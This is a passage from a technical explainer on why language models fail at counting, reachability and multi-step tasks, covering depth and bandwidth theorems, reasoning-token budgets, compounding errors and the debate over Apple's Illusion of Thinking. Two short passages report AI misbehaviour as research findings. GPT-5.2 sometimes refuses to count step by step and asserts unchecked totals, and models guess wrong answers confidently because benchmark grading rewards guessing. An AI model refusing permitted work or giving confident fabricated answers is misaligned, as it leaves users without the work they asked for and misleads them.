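A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can fetch "Helen" and the second can fetch her profession. Peng told Quanta Magazine that the proof was not easy to extend to deeper models. The extension came in December 2024, when Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, made the chain of lookups as long as the stack of layers. Their task has $L$ lookups, and each one after the first uses the previous result together with another item from the question. A model with $L$ layers cannot solve it if

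$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt in tokens.

This is the limit mentioned earlier that needs no unproved conjecture. The proof avoids the usual obstacles in circuit complexity because early positions in a text-generating model cannot attend to later ones. The prompt lists the tables in reverse, so the model processes the table for the last lookup first, before any token that could indicate which entry will matter. A transformer whose positions can attend in both directions needs only about $\log L$ layers for the same task.

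The theorem is useless for predicting where errors begin, because it applies only to prompts of at least $(Hdp)^{2^{4L}}$ tokens. With GPT-3's heads, $Hdp$ is 196,608, so even a one-layer model would need a prompt of about $10^{85}$ tokens, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For 96 layers, the number of tokens would have about $2 \times 10^{116}$ digits. Much of the gap between these lengths and realistic prompts comes from the method of proof, since the simpler argument with Faye and Grace already limits one layer at about 14,350 people. The follow-up work has not closed the gap. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), which covers models that mix ordinary attention with a variety that needs less computation, uses hard prompts of up to $(Hdp)^{4 \cdot 16^L}$ tokens.

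Chen and colleagues also show that one extra layer makes the task easy, even for a narrow model. The theorem therefore concerns chains with about as many steps as the model has layers, which is far from the case of a 96-layer model combining two facts. These theorems also don't justify labeling every multi-step question as hard, because the limit doesn't apply to every question that combines facts. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves composition bounds for state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. It points out that such a bound carries over to another task only if one can rewrite function composition as that task without needing much more memory or changing the order in which the information arrives.

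### A short summary and a few tokens

In theory, then, real models have more than enough capacity for the tasks on which people have seen them fail. Schnabel and colleagues accept this but conjecture that a trained model can accurately pass only a small amount of information from earlier positions to later ones, however wide its vectors are. They call this amount its effective bandwidth and built a simplified machine, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), to work out which tasks a small bandwidth would rule out.

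Cut the input at any point, for instance after review 250 of 500. The part before the cut is the prefix and the part after it is the suffix. A BAPO has three components:

- The prefix oracle $f$ reads only the prefix and writes a summary of $a$ bits.
- The attention function $g$ sees the whole suffix. It considers each prefix token separately, along with its position, and either selects it or doesn't. At most $b$ selected tokens get through.
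- The suffix oracle $h$ receives the summary, the selected tokens and the suffix, and computes the answer.

If $p(x_1 \ldots x_n)$ is the correct answer, the BAPO solves the task when

$$h\big(f(x_1 \ldots x_k),\, G,\, x_{k+1} \ldots x_n,\, k\big) = p(x_1 \ldots x_n)$$

for every cut $k$ and every permitted set $G$ of selected tokens. If $g$ selects more than $b$ tokens, the answer has to come out right whichever $b$ of them get through. All three components have unlimited computing power, so only communication can make a task difficult. A task is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

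The question "Is review 212 positive?" is easy, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If review 212 is in the suffix, $h$ can read it. If it is in the prefix, $g$ selects the token at position 212. Checking whether two long lists are identical is also easy, with one bit and one token, because a single mismatch proves that they differ and $g$ can search for one. Without attention, this would require sending the whole first list.

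Tasks are also easy when everything so far can be summarized as one of a fixed number of possibilities. Parity needs one bit, and following the ball under five cups needs three, enough to record which cup it is under at the cut. But the number of bits grows with the number of possibilities, so recording the full arrangement of ten cups takes 22.

Majority is different because no fixed number of bits can hold the number of positive reviews so far for every list. That number can take more values as the list gets longer. A count of up to 500 fits in nine bits, but a count of up to a million needs 20.

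### Two prefixes with the same summary

We can prove that no summary shorter than a count is enough by finding two prefixes with different counts that share a summary. Suppose the summary of the first 250 reviews has only seven bits. There are 128 possible summaries, but 251 possible counts of positive reviews, from 0 to 250. Two prefixes with different counts must therefore get the same summary, say one with 120 positive reviews and one with 126. If 127 of the remaining 250 reviews are positive, the totals are 247 and 253, so the correct answer is "no" for the first list and "yes" for the second. But $h$ receives the same summary and the same remaining reviews both times, so it gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

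Attention doesn't help much. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the summary must grow in proportion to $\log n$ even if $b$ grows almost as fast as the list, for example like $n^{0.99}$. The full proof pads all the competing prefixes with the same extra reviews, half of them positive and half negative, at the positions that $g$ would select. An unlucky choice of $b$ tokens is then all padding, so it is the same for every prefix.

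For reachability, the prefix can contain all the links in a network while the suffix names only the two points, so the summary has to work for any pair of points. In a network with $m$ links, either $a$ or $b$ must grow at least roughly as fast as the cube root of $m$. This is a much stronger limit than the one for majority.

A bandwidth limit and a depth limit sort the same tasks differently:

| Task | By depth | By information flow | Enough to carry across the cut |
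|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Easy | Easy | One token |
| Parity | Easy | Easy | One bit |
| Ball under five cups | Hard, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Easy | Three bits |
| Majority | Easy | Hard | A count, about $\log_2 n$ bits |
| Graph reachability | Hard, if L ≠ NL | Hard | The full list of links |

Composing a few facts means following a chain of lookups, which a BAPO with one round of attention seems unable to do. Schnabel and colleagues also define a version with several rounds, which is closer to a real model with several layers. They prove that this version can follow such chains, while majority and reachability remain hard for it. Counting is therefore a better example of an information bottleneck than the family questions that started this line of work.

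An obvious objection to the majority label is that nine bits is very little. Each of the 12,288 numbers in a GPT-3 vector has 16 bits, and a model with an effective bandwidth of 20 bits could count to a million without a mistake. So the label matters in practice only if the bandwidth of real models is tiny, and no theorem implies that it is. Schnabel and colleagues infer it from experiments and admit that they don't know the cause. They speculate that low bandwidth might be useful, because a model that doesn't copy its input exactly may generalize better.

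The theory also has no proved connection to transformers, as Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge. Two of them, Schnabel and Tomlinson, helped design the BAPO. The BAPO is more powerful than a transformer in that its parts have unlimited computing power and exact position information, but it is more limited in that $g$ can select only raw tokens and not the results of earlier processing. Altabaa and colleagues also found that small transformers can learn majority on strings of bits, even though the theory classifies that problem as hard.

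### Tests on GPT, Claude and Gemini

Schnabel and colleagues tested six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The models had to fill in a fixed answer format immediately, so they couldn't write out intermediate steps. There were 100 instances of each task at sizes of roughly 6, 50, 100 and 200. In yes-or-no tasks, half the instances had the answer "yes" and half "no". With 100 instances, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

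On the easy tasks, most models stayed accurate at every problem size. On majority, reachability and a third hard task (finding two numbers in a list that sum to zero when added to a given third), accuracy was low or fell quickly as problem size grew. The larger model in each family usually did better than the smaller one on these tasks, but at size 200 no model beat guessing.

Since the easy and hard tasks used inputs of similar size, length alone can't account for the difference. But the majority lists were unusually close. The longest had 201 bits, split 101 to 100, whereas a random list of that length has an average margin of about 11. A model that always counts to within 2% would be close to guessing on a split of 101 to 100 but would get 120 to 81 right every time. The test therefore shows that these models couldn't count exactly in one pass, but not that they would misjudge a typical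 vote.

Some other results fit the labels less well. The models struggled to decide whether two lists of integers had a number in common, although the task is BAPO-easy. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble keeping track of positions. They attribute a weaker result on another easy task to the way models represent integers. Finding the one item that appears only once should get harder as the number of different items grows, but accuracy fell less than on the other hard tasks. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that lengthening the lists was a poor substitute for increasing the number of different items. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, so they could not have helped anyone forecast them.

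Two further tests used material closer to ordinary work. In one, Schnabel and colleagues took five-star and one-star hotel reviews, used a small model to confirm that each text matched its rating, and asked models two questions about sets of these reviews. The models were good at finding the single negative review in a positive set, a task like index. They were much worse at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive. The larger side always had three more reviews than the other, so the percentage margin shrank as the set grew (the split was 53 to 50 in a set of about 100). The hotel chain's split of 257 to 243 has about the same percentage margin, on a list nearly five times as long.

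The other test used short Python programs made up of assignments such as `x3 = x0` and `x9 = x3`. Each program contained two chains of assignments, one starting from "a" and the other from "b", and the model had to determine whether a given variable ended up as "a". This is a reachability problem, and accuracy was again poor. Most programmers would not consider it difficult, so the theory helped identify a risk that isn't obvious from reading the query.

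Schnabel and colleagues then let the models reason. Reasoning in up to 250 words helped a little on small inputs, and two models trained to reason at length did very well, often using thousands of tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) extends the BAPO to estimate how many reasoning tokens a task requires.

They also caution that a model can still fail on a problem labeled easy. For instance, the theory leaves out errors caused by tokenization, where the pieces a model splits its text into don't match the items it has to count. A filter based on BAPO labels would miss those errors in a deployed system.

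### Counting many different things

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies counting with the actual parts of a transformer. In its main task, the model must report how many times the last item in a list appears in that list. An attention head computes an average, which stays the same if the list is written out twice, even though every count doubles. The model therefore also needs information about the list's length, which it can get from positional information.

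They describe two ways to count. In the first, each of the $m$ different items gets its own direction in the vector space. Averaging all the vectors produces a histogram, and the feed-forward network reads off the required entry. The $m$ directions can be fully separate only if the vectors have at least $m$ numbers. With fewer, the items interfere, and when $m$ is at least twice the vector length, some lists produce an error that grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

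The second way works with much shorter vectors. The last position attends only to items identical to its own. If there are $c$ of them, each receives a weight of $1/c$, and the feed-forward network has to turn $1/c$ back into $c$. The fractions get closer together as counts grow (1/100 and 1/101 differ by about 0.0001). Yehudai and colleagues prove that the network's width must grow in proportion to the length of the list.

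Their limit for a harder task, finding the count of the most frequent item, resembles the composition bound. A single layer with $h$ heads needs $dhp$ to be at least proportional to the smaller of $m$ and $n$, because it must at least detect whether any item occurs both early and late in the list. That problem is easy by the BAPO definition, since $g$ has access to the whole suffix and can select any earlier item that recurs there. GPT, Claude and Gemini had trouble with essentially the same problem when it was posed about two lists of integers. But the one-layer bound can't explain their trouble, because a single layer with GPT-3's heads has a capacity of nearly 200,000 bits and the lists had at most about 200 items.

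Yehudai and colleagues explain that the argument fails for deeper models because intermediate layers can spread information over all $n$ positions. For those models they prove instead that the network must become more sensitive to small changes in its input, by a factor of at least about

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{R}\, m^{1/d},$$

where $R$ is now the maximum length of an item's vector and $d$ is how many numbers it contains. They conclude that a large vocabulary makes exact counting practically unlearnable. But the exponent $1/d$ makes the effect of vocabulary very small. With 50,000 different items and vectors as wide as GPT-3's, $m^{1/d}$ is 1.0009. Even with 512 items and 64 numbers per vector, it is only 1.10.

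They trained small transformers in the range covered by that last case, and counting broke down. With vectors of 16 to 64 numbers, errors grew as the vocabulary expanded past the vector length, and eventually the models did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this but didn't prevent it. The pattern is consistent with the histogram method running out of directions, but it doesn't establish that the task was beyond the networks, since they could have used the other method or a combination. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can in principle decide any property of counts that polynomial inequalities can express, such as whether the square of the number of positive reviews exceeds the product of the numbers of neutral and negative ones.

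Yehudai and colleagues also asked four pretrained models with roughly two to four billion weights for an immediate count. All four got worse as lists grew longer, which Yehudai and colleagues attribute to the architecture. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, trained mainly on general text, got much worse. Qwen 2.5, whose training included a lot of code and mathematics, and Phi 3.5, trained mostly on synthetic text about logic, made far smaller errors. Because all four are transformers of similar size, the large gap between the two pairs more likely comes from their training data.

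## The case that reasoning tokens turn limits into budgets

The limits on depth and information flow apply to a single pass, but many deployed models write reasoning tokens before they answer. Researchers who take the second position accept those limits but predict errors differently. Given enough intermediate text, a model can in principle compute anything that a computer can. A task's complexity then predicts how many tokens a right answer needs, and the model should fail when its token budget is smaller than that. For the hotel chain, the forecast would be the number of tokens needed to count 500 reviews.

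### Simulating a computer with two bits and three tokens

Schnabel and colleagues proved that a BAPO with reasoning tokens can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state from a short fixed list. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move the head.

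The BAPO simulates the machine by writing out the whole tape after every step, with the state just to the left of the cell under the head. Suppose the machine has to decide whether the number of ones on its tape is odd, and its states are E (even so far) and O (odd so far). On the tape 1 0 1, the BAPO writes:

| Steps taken | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | E 1 0 1 |
| 1 | 1 O 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 O 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 E |

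Each line copies the one before, except right next to the state. To write the next symbol, the BAPO attends to three tokens: the symbol in the same place one line earlier, the symbol before that, and the old state with its position. It also needs the symbol that was under the head. Attention scores each token separately, so it can't find a symbol by the fact that it comes after the state. A two-bit summary carries that symbol instead. Two bits and three tokens are enough for any problem a computer can solve, so every BAPO-hard task becomes a series of BAPO-easy steps.

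Simulating a run of $t$ steps on a tape of $s$ cells this way takes about $t(s+1)$ tokens. Checking 500 reviews for parity would therefore take about 250,000 tokens, even though a BAPO can do it in a single pass. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal found a simulation for transformers that needs fewer reasoning tokens, at most one per step of the machine.

Both constructions show only what a transformer can express, so training may never produce them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied which step-by-step procedures a transformer can learn from short examples and then apply correctly to much longer ones. Assuming an idealized form of training, a fixed set of symbols and the usual ways of encoding position, they proved that the learnable procedures solve only problems in TC0, so reasoning tokens don't lift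 the single-pass limit. The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest of several entries for the same item, and each of the two constructions relies on one of these operations.

A format that gives every cell its own label and records each change of value avoids both problems. With this format, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, provided the supply of labels grows with the problem. In experiments, labels and recorded changes helped small transformers trained from scratch and three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The hotel chain should probably number its reviews before asking a model to count them.

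Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to follow the ball under five cups step by step. But the learned method works only up to a constant multiple of the training length, because many different shuffles move the ball between the same two cups, and this ambiguity draws the model's attention to irrelevant steps. For tasks without that ambiguity, such as following the turns of a dial, the method extends much further. Repeatedly training the model on its own solutions also extended the method for the cups, doubling the solvable length each time.

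### How the number of tokens grows

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson and colleagues define a task's token complexity as the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which a constant-bandwidth BAPO can solve every instance of size $n$. They prove that it grows at least in proportion to $n$ for majority and for triplet matching (finding two numbers in a list that sum to zero with a given third), and at least in proportion to the number of links for reachability. In an example from their plain-language summary, the reasoning needed to find out whether one can get from Seattle to Austin by bus grows with the size of the bus network.

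The proof extends the argument about two prefixes with the same summary. Suppose that two lists have different counts before the cut but the same summary, and that attention selects only tokens the two lists share. The BAPO then writes the same first reasoning token for both. This token comes after the cut, so the text after the cut is still identical. If attention again selects only shared tokens, the second reasoning token is identical too. If this continues at every step, both runs end with the same answer, which is wrong for one of the lists.

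Only attention could tell the lists apart, by selecting a token on which they differ. It gets at most $b$ tokens per step. The proof therefore puts shared padding in every position that attention would prefer, for each step, each of the $2^a$ possible summaries and each of the $2^a + 1$ list endings it considers. If the BAPO writes $T$ reasoning tokens, about $2^{2a+2}\,bT$ positions of padding are enough. On any longer list the BAPO can fail, so it needs

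$$T \gtrsim \frac{n}{2^{2a+2}\,b}.$$

With the two bits and three tokens of the Turing machine simulation, this is $n/192$, or three tokens for 500 reviews. The theorem shows that the number of tokens needed keeps growing with the length of the list, but its constant is far too small to give a useful estimate of that number.

Known methods give an upper bound on the number of tokens needed. Keeping a running count takes about one token per item if the model can write each count as a single token, and about $n \log n$ tokens if it has to write the count in bits. Tomlinson and colleagues had to restrict the BAPO for this setting because, in the original version, a model could copy out its whole input, and any cut would then leave a complete copy on one side. Since the BAPO's parts have unlimited computing power, it could then solve any problem in $n+1$ tokens, even one that no computer can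 solve. The restricted version allows only summaries that a BAPO could compute piece by piece.

| Task | Tokens must grow at least like | A known method uses about |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n \log n$ |
| Triplet matching in $n$ numbers | $n$ | $n$ |
| Reachability with $n$ points and $m$ links | $m$ | $n^2$ |
| Following a chain of $\kappa$ pointers | | $\kappa$ |
| Parity, index | | 1 |

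Pointer chasing shows that a hard task doesn't always need many reasoning tokens. Given a list of 500 employees and their managers, a model can find who is ten levels above Maria by writing down her manager, then that manager's manager, and so on. This takes ten tokens however long the list is. Yet Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a BAPO with a fixed number of attention rounds can't follow long enough chains in a single pass.

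Analyses based on depth give different token requirements. Tomlinson and colleagues point to a 2024 result by Zhiyuan Li and others that a transformer with only about $\log n$ reasoning tokens still cannot solve problems outside TC0. Following the five cups must therefore take more tokens than that, if TC0 and NC1 differ. Another group proved in 2025 that parity needs a number of tokens proportional to $n$ on a simplified transformer whose attention heads each pick out a single position, while a BAPO needs no intermediate text for it. The number of tokens a task needs therefore depends on which model of a transformer the theorist uses.

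Running time gives an argument that covers problems in general. An ordinary computer can simulate one pass over $n$ tokens in about $n^2$ operations. If a transformer solved a problem with $T$ reasoning tokens, the computer could solve it in about $Tn^2$ operations by simulating every pass (as long as the reasoning is not much longer than the input). So if every algorithm for the problem takes at least $t(n)$ operations, then, up to a constant factor,

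$$T \geq \frac{t(n)}{n^2}.$$

At about $n^2$ operations per token, a problem that required $n^3$ operations would need at least about $n$ reasoning tokens. This is a sounder version of Sikka and Sikka's argument because it counts the reasoning tokens. But it requires proof that no faster algorithm exists, and for specific problems in P, almost nobody has proved more than that an algorithm must read its input. Reading the input takes only $n$ steps, so that bound doesn't show that any reasoning tokens are needed. The argument does imply that no polynomial number of reasoning tokens is enough for the hardest problems in NP, unless P = NP.

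### Token counts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens two commercial models used on the three tasks. They used problem sizes of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" instances of each task at each size. The lists for the majority task were split as evenly as possible, for example 51 to 50. They left out Claude because Anthropic's interface didn't report reasoning tokens and required a budget of at least 1,024.

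| Setting | Majority | Triplet matching | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing |
| GPT-5.2, low, medium or high reasoning | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 128 tokens | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, free to reason | Falls to about 75% at larger sizes | Better, but slips at larger sizes | Much better |
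| GPT-5.2, 50 or 100 written words | Poor | Gap partly closed | Gap partly closed |
| GPT-5.2, 200 written words | Poor | Near-perfect at 101 | Near-perfect at 101 |

The number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly linearly with problem size on all three tasks. Its averages were at most 3,000 tokens, judging by the paper's plot, since the paper doesn't list the exact values. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size 101. In earlier tests by Schnabel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes used more than 10,000.

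Linear growth alone is weak evidence for the theory, since any method that goes through a list item by item produces it. A comparison with BAPO-easy tasks is more convincing. When GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in a list or check whether two strings were equal, its token use levelled off as the inputs grew. On a third easy task, finding the last even number in a list, token use kept rising but stayed far below that on the hard tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the model has trouble keeping track of positions.

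The single-pass limit also still seems to apply to newer models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 ended up guessing on majority and reachability, as the 2024 models had.

In the tests with written words, Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words before answering. The results for triplet matching and reachability fit the idea of a budget well. At size 101, 100 words were too few and 200 were enough. The reachability networks had up to three links per point, which often created shortcuts, so a harder network of the same size could need more words. Lee, Che and Peng found a similar threshold in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). They gave models many instructions to shorten their reasoning and concluded that each question has a minimum number of tokens below which the model fails.

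GPT-5.2 went wrong on Majority for another reason. It often wrote down a total without counting, and sometimes refused to count step by step. In one 25-bit example, it stated that there were 13 ones and got the answer wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues presume that the refusals come from OpenAI's efforts to stop the model revealing its internal reasoning. The model had room to count and very probably could have, since it was near-perfect on the same task with internal reasoning. A sufficient budget therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it for the right steps.

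The Gemini figures allow a rough forecast for a fixed budget. At size 101, 8,000 to 9,000 tokens come to between 79 and 89 per item. The largest reasoning budget that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts is 32,768 tokens. If its use grows in proportion to the list, the budget runs out at

$$n = \frac{32{,}768}{89} \approx 370 \quad\text{to}\quad n = \frac{32{,}768}{79} \approx 410$$

items. The hotel chain's 500 reviews would take 40,000 to 45,000 tokens, so the model would have to stop early or switch to a cheaper method, and it would be at risk of error either way.

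This calculation extrapolates from a single size, and the result would change with a model that used fewer tokens. More seriously, Gemini's accuracy on majority had already dropped to about 75% when it was using barely a quarter of its maximum budget. The calculation predicts where the model can no longer finish using its usual method, but errors can begin much earlier.

### Errors that compound

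One likely reason is that long reasoning has more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting $T$ steps right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^T.$$

A count of 500 reviews comes out exactly right 0.7% of the time with $p = 0.99$ and 61% of the time with $p = 0.999$. To reach 90%, the model can make only one mistake in about 4,700 steps. For tasks whose token cost grows in proportion to their size, the success rate falls exponentially with size, even with an unlimited token budget.

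Nouha Dziri and colleagues brought this argument into the study of language models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested models up to GPT-4 on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. They also proved that, under similar assumptions, the probability of an error approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of steps grows. The formula is still in use, although the models they tested are long out of date.

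The estimate $p^T$ can be badly wrong when individual mistakes don't change the answer. At 99% accuracy per step, a count of 500 reviews contains five mistakes on average, so the exact total is usually wrong. But if 243 of the reviews are positive, the majority verdict changes only if the count is too high by at least eight, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. A model with this error rate would nearly always give the right verdict, even though $p^T$ is below 1%.

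Self-correction also breaks the formula. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong notices and repairs its mistake with probability $r$ at each later step. Over many steps, its chance of being on the right track no longer falls to zero but settles at

$$\frac{r}{(1-p) + r}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.05$, this is 83%, however long the reasoning gets. The repair rate matters as much as the error rate, and it depends on whether mistakes are visible in the text. A model that has written down an impossible position in a game can spot it later. But if it skips a review while counting, the text shows the mistake only if the model numbered the reviews. Repairs also stop when the model starts to write its final answer, because it can't take back tokens that a user or a program will read.

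A task may require long reasoning, but longer reasoning also increases the risk of compounding errors. Tomlinson and colleagues cite Yuyang Wu and others, who found that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, so each problem has a best length.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a much-discussed paper from Apple, tested what happens to reasoning models as problems get longer. It used four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping red and blue checkers along a line, taking pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together, and rearranging stacks of blocks. Five models, including o3-mini,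 DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each made 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied from model to model, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as difficulty rose, but near the collapse they began to use fewer, although most were far below their token limits. This decrease in token use was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

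Compounding errors would produce some sort of collapse. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies an error-compounding model to the same four puzzles, gives the shortest solution as $2^N - 1$ moves for $N$ disks, compared with $(N+1)^2 - 1$ for $N$ checkers of each colour. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight 64% of the time, ten 17% and eleven 3%. A model could therefore fail suddenly over three or four disks without any special limit on its reasoning.

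The Apple group also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same sizes as before. This is consistent with the errors arising in executing the steps rather than in finding a plan. In failed attempts, the models often settled on a wrong solution early and used the rest of their reasoning on it, so their repair rate was apparently close to zero.

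A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same move, on average, in any puzzle long enough to contain one. The falling effort also complicates forecasts based on budgets, because an operator who knows how many tokens a model is allowed to use and how many the task requires still has to predict how many the model will write.

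Critics replied that the puzzles themselves caused some of the failures. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models ran into output limits, and estimates about ten tokens per move. If a model lists its moves once, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. If it repeats the complete list at every step of its reasoning, it needs about $5(2^N - 1)^2$ tokens, and 64,000 are enough for only six disks. The models began to fail at eight disks, where a single list takes only 2,550 tokens, so the objection depends on the assumption that they repeat the list at every step.

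*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment in October 2025 with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No model ran out of tokens, and actual use stayed below the quadratic estimate. Token limits were therefore not the main cause of failure, although a model might still have cut its answer short because a full one would be long.

The objection to the river puzzle is stronger. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a boat for $k$ people, $N$ pairs can cross only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k - 1$. The Apple group used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and failures on those puzzles are no evidence about reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves.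 It typically made its first mistake after about four moves.

These collapse points come from 2025 models, so a forecast for a newer model would need new measurements. The comparison between puzzles is more useful. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but couldn't solve a river puzzle that takes 11. Neither the length of the solution nor the number of possibilities to search explains this. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger river puzzles in training because they are rare on the web.

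## The case that training explains errors better than complexity does

Researchers in the third camp expect errors like Claude's failure on the short river puzzle. They accept the theorems about depth and information flow, but argue that most of the errors people see come from training. The training data may have contained too little on the subject, or graders may have rewarded the model for guessing. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, may have missed a solution that the network could represent. If they are right, an operator who wants to predict errors should consider how familiar a query is to the model as well as how much computation it needs.

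### Generating answers and recognizing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make an argument about data that would hold for any architecture. It concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet had post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour.

The argument starts from the fact that anyone can use a language model to judge answers as well as to generate them. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are random members of $E$. Count the model as accepting a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for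 "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is how often it generates an error, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 corrects for the half-and-half mix. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates strings it accepts and how often such strings occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could fit the text better by scaling the probabilities of all those strings up or down together.

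The proof covers the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model wrongly accepts 10% of $E$, it generates those errors at least 10% of the time, because it gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$. If it wrongly rejects valid strings that make up 10% of the training text, it must also generate rejected strings 10% of the time, to within $\delta$. Nearly all of these must be errors, because each valid string among them has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

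### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Suppose the training text contains ten million statements of people's birthdays, and two million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. So about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw. If it answers those questions with random dates, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

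Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. With $N$ statements, of which a fraction $\text{sr}$ are single mentions, a model's error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

$$\text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The 2 is the number of valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), and the third term allows for sampling error. In this example, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.042$, or about 15%, of the questions wrong. The paper also proves that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20% wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term is 0.90, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore useless.

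Complexity theory would not have predicted these errors. Looking up a birthday requires little depth and little information flow. A deeper network or a larger token budget wouldn't help, because the information is missing, but a search engine might supply it.

The bound doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable, though some writers have argued that it is on other grounds. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would have a large $\delta$, because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in its training text. Developers could get a model to decline more often after pretraining, so Kalai and colleagues also have to explain why models still guess.

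### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute such behaviour largely to the benchmarks that developers compete on. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

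Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which is a slip), and the 30% guess loses 1.8 points on average.

The incentive is real, but Kalai and colleagues infer its effect from the scoring rules rather than measuring it by training models under both schemes. Better grading would also reduce confident errors only by turning some wrong answers into admissions of ignorance. It wouldn't increase the number of right answers, because it wouldn't teach a model facts it doesn't know, such as someone's birthday.

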